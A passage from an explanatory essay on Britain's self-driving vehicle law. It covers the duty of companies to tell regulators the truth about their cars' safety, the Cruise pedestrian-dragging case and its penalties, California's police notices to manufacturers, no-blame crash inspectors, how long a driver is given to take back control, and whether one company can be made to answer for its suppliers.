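The draft has ten principles about how a car behaves, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department decided that explainability was "best dealt with elsewhere". That is reasonable for a driving test, since a car can drive dangerously even if its decisions can be explained. But the other rules will then have to ensure that investigators can find out what went wrong.

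Part of the Act is already in use. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles, including in trials without a safety driver. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid robotaxi service on 3 September without such a permit. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles, so each has a driver who is legally responsible throughout the journey. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

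These drivers have no user-in-charge immunity, because their cars are not authorised under the Act. They have to watch software that does most of the driving, and they answer for its mistakes, much like the operator in Tempe. At the time of the launch, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process for running cars without a driver.

The government issues permits for driverless taxis in London, but Transport for London (TfL) can refuse consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should have the licensing power itself. The committee heard about cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and dealing poorly with emergency services. TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has not said when.

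### What companies must tell the regulator

A named company can answer properly for a car only if it is honest about what the car does. The Act makes it a crime to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information when the rules or a formal notice require it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

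A company can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. The rules may require a company to nominate a person, with their consent, to be responsible for its safety information. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, that person is guilty too unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

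This gives the nominated person a strong incentive to check what the company sends, but the Act doesn't require that person to be senior. A company could choose a compliance officer who has no power to make engineers report bad news. The duty would then fail the test proposed by Porter and colleagues that a duty must be achievable, so the detailed rules should require the nominated person to have enough authority.

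The Act also makes it an offence to promote a car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely and legally drive itself. Advertising like Tesla's Autopilot commercial could break this rule. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the government published its response to a consultation on marketing terms in July 2026.

### What Cruise left out

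A crash in San Francisco shows why a duty to be candid matters. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped.

The car then moved again, because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and responded by pulling over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, and the driver who had hit her first fled.

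Cruise met several regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show the full video in their meetings but that internet problems had probably interfered. The staff relied on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

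| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| Federal road safety regulator, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement over a false report |

The three payments total $2,112,500, and all were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for hitting the woman. They were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more because it could no longer run driverless taxis in California. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

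The regulators needed to know that the car had driven off with someone underneath it. They could see that this was wrong without understanding the neural network. The explanation of the misclassified impact became useful afterwards, when Cruise had to correct the software.

Under the British Act, leaving the dragging out of a required report would probably be an offence, because knowing about it would change any reasonable person's view of how safe the cars were. The meetings are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether it was misleading to show a video that may have cut out, without mentioning what came next. The government could avoid that argument by specifying what a company must report after a crash, including everything the car did until somebody made it safe.

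The 14-year offence would not cover the woman's injuries, because Cruise withheld the information only after she was hurt. It could apply if withholding it had kept the cars on the road and another car had later dragged someone.

### California's notices to companies

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV, which can investigate and, if necessary, restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

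Police can issue California's notice when a car has no driver, but unlike a ticket, it carries no automatic fine. Britain's regulator will be able to fine a company directly for the same U-turn. However, the government has not yet set the maximum penalty, and the Department for Transport expects the regulator to try advice, warnings and discussion before formal sanctions. California's law has the advantage of giving the officer who sees the offence a simple procedure, while in Britain ministers still have to decide which incidents the police must report.

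Neither approach requires a police officer to know why the car turned. A DMV official who receives 50 notices about illegal U-turns by one manufacturer's cars would have good reason to order a repair, even without an explanation for any of the turns.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

The Act also creates inspectors who investigate crashes to prevent future ones. They work like Britain's existing investigators of air, rail and marine accidents. Their reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but not opinions on who was to blame or who should pay.

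The idea is that people will admit mistakes more readily to someone who isn't trying to punish them. For example, an engineer might tell an inspector that she had suspected a car could drag a pedestrian. But the Act leaves ministers to decide whether courts can use what inspectors collect. Until they decide, a careful lawyer might tell her to say as little as possible. Inspectors can compel her to answer anyway, and can generally interview a suspect before the police do.

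Under this arrangement, a victim may read a thorough account of a crash without learning who will answer for it. The NTSB's report on Tempe had the same limitation. Britain reduces the problem by giving a separate regulator the power to demand answers, reach a decision and impose a sanction. Statements that the regulator compels people to make can't be used against them in most criminal trials, but they can be used in trials for offences such as giving false safety information.

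Both bodies will still depend heavily on the companies. The Department for Transport acknowledges that regulation "will rely on information provided by" self-driving entities, and that encryption and proprietary software could make data hard to read. Officials can get a warrant to search a company's premises and seize its computers, but they may not recognise what data is missing. Tesla had told the Key Largo victims that it never received the crash file.

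International guidelines now being drafted would help by requiring each car to record when it starts and stops driving itself, when a person brakes or steers, and when it detects a collision. A serious event would also make the car store sensor data. Existing crash recorders cover a short period before, during and after an incident, but the Cruise car did some of its worst damage after it had stopped, which a recording that ended too soon would miss.

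Companies also supply much of the evidence that their cars are safe. The government's consultation on safety principles cites a Waymo study that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, based on 56.7 million miles of driving on American roads. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that such results would carry over to London.

### Ten seconds to take over

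The user-in-charge may be watching a film when a transition demand arrives. A United Nations rule on automated lane-keeping gives people at least 10 seconds to take control. The Act sets no minimum, and the draft international regulation for more capable systems leaves each manufacturer to justify its own figure.

Ten seconds is much longer than the 2 to 4 seconds that an attentive driver would have had in Tempe, but a person who has not looked at the road for half an hour must first find the hazard, understand it and decide what to do. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), the car travels 313 metres in ten seconds, so it has to identify the problem at least that far ahead. This is feasible for the end of an authorised road but not for a child who runs out from behind a van.

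The Act deals with this fairly well, because the car must keep driving safely throughout the period. It can't simply pass a sudden emergency to the user, which is roughly what Uber's design did. The remaining weakness is after the period ends. A car that stops in a motorway lane may have taken the safest action available and still cause a crash, for which the user could be prosecuted. A longer period would make the user's duty to take over fairer, but the car would have to detect problems from further away.

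The department has asked for evidence on how well people resume control and whether they need training. It should test this with people who have been watching a film for an hour, since volunteers who expect an alarm will probably do better than real users.

### Whether one company can answer for its suppliers

A self-driving car may combine one company's sensors with another's neural network and a third's maps. If a supplier hides a fault that causes a crash, making the self-driving entity answer for it can look unfair. It might also make the supplier less careful, because someone else is registered as responsible.

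But the entity is in a much better position than a driver who takes the blame for a company's mistakes. It can test parts before it sells the car, refuse to use them, and require suppliers by contract to pay for faulty ones. The cyclist should not have to wait while these companies argue about a sensor. An insurer that has paid the cyclist can also pursue the manufacturer, so the money does not have to come from the entity alone.

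The entity responsible for a car could still run out of money. The department suggests that an entity might prove its financial standing with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance, in proportion to the size of its operation. This would help small companies enter the market, but it could also let a large group register a subsidiary with little money. If the subsidiary went bankrupt after a serious crash, nobody might be left to update the remaining cars. The government could prevent this by requiring a guarantee from the parent company.

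The regulator's powers over suppliers are also weaker than they should be. The regulator can send formal demands for information only to self-driving entities and licensed operators, and can demand interviews only with people who have done paid work for them. The no-blame inspectors can require information from anyone, including a supplier, but they can't punish what they find. If a faulty sensor caused Nadia's car to run the red light, the official who can impose a fine might have to rely on the self-driving entity for the supplier's test results.
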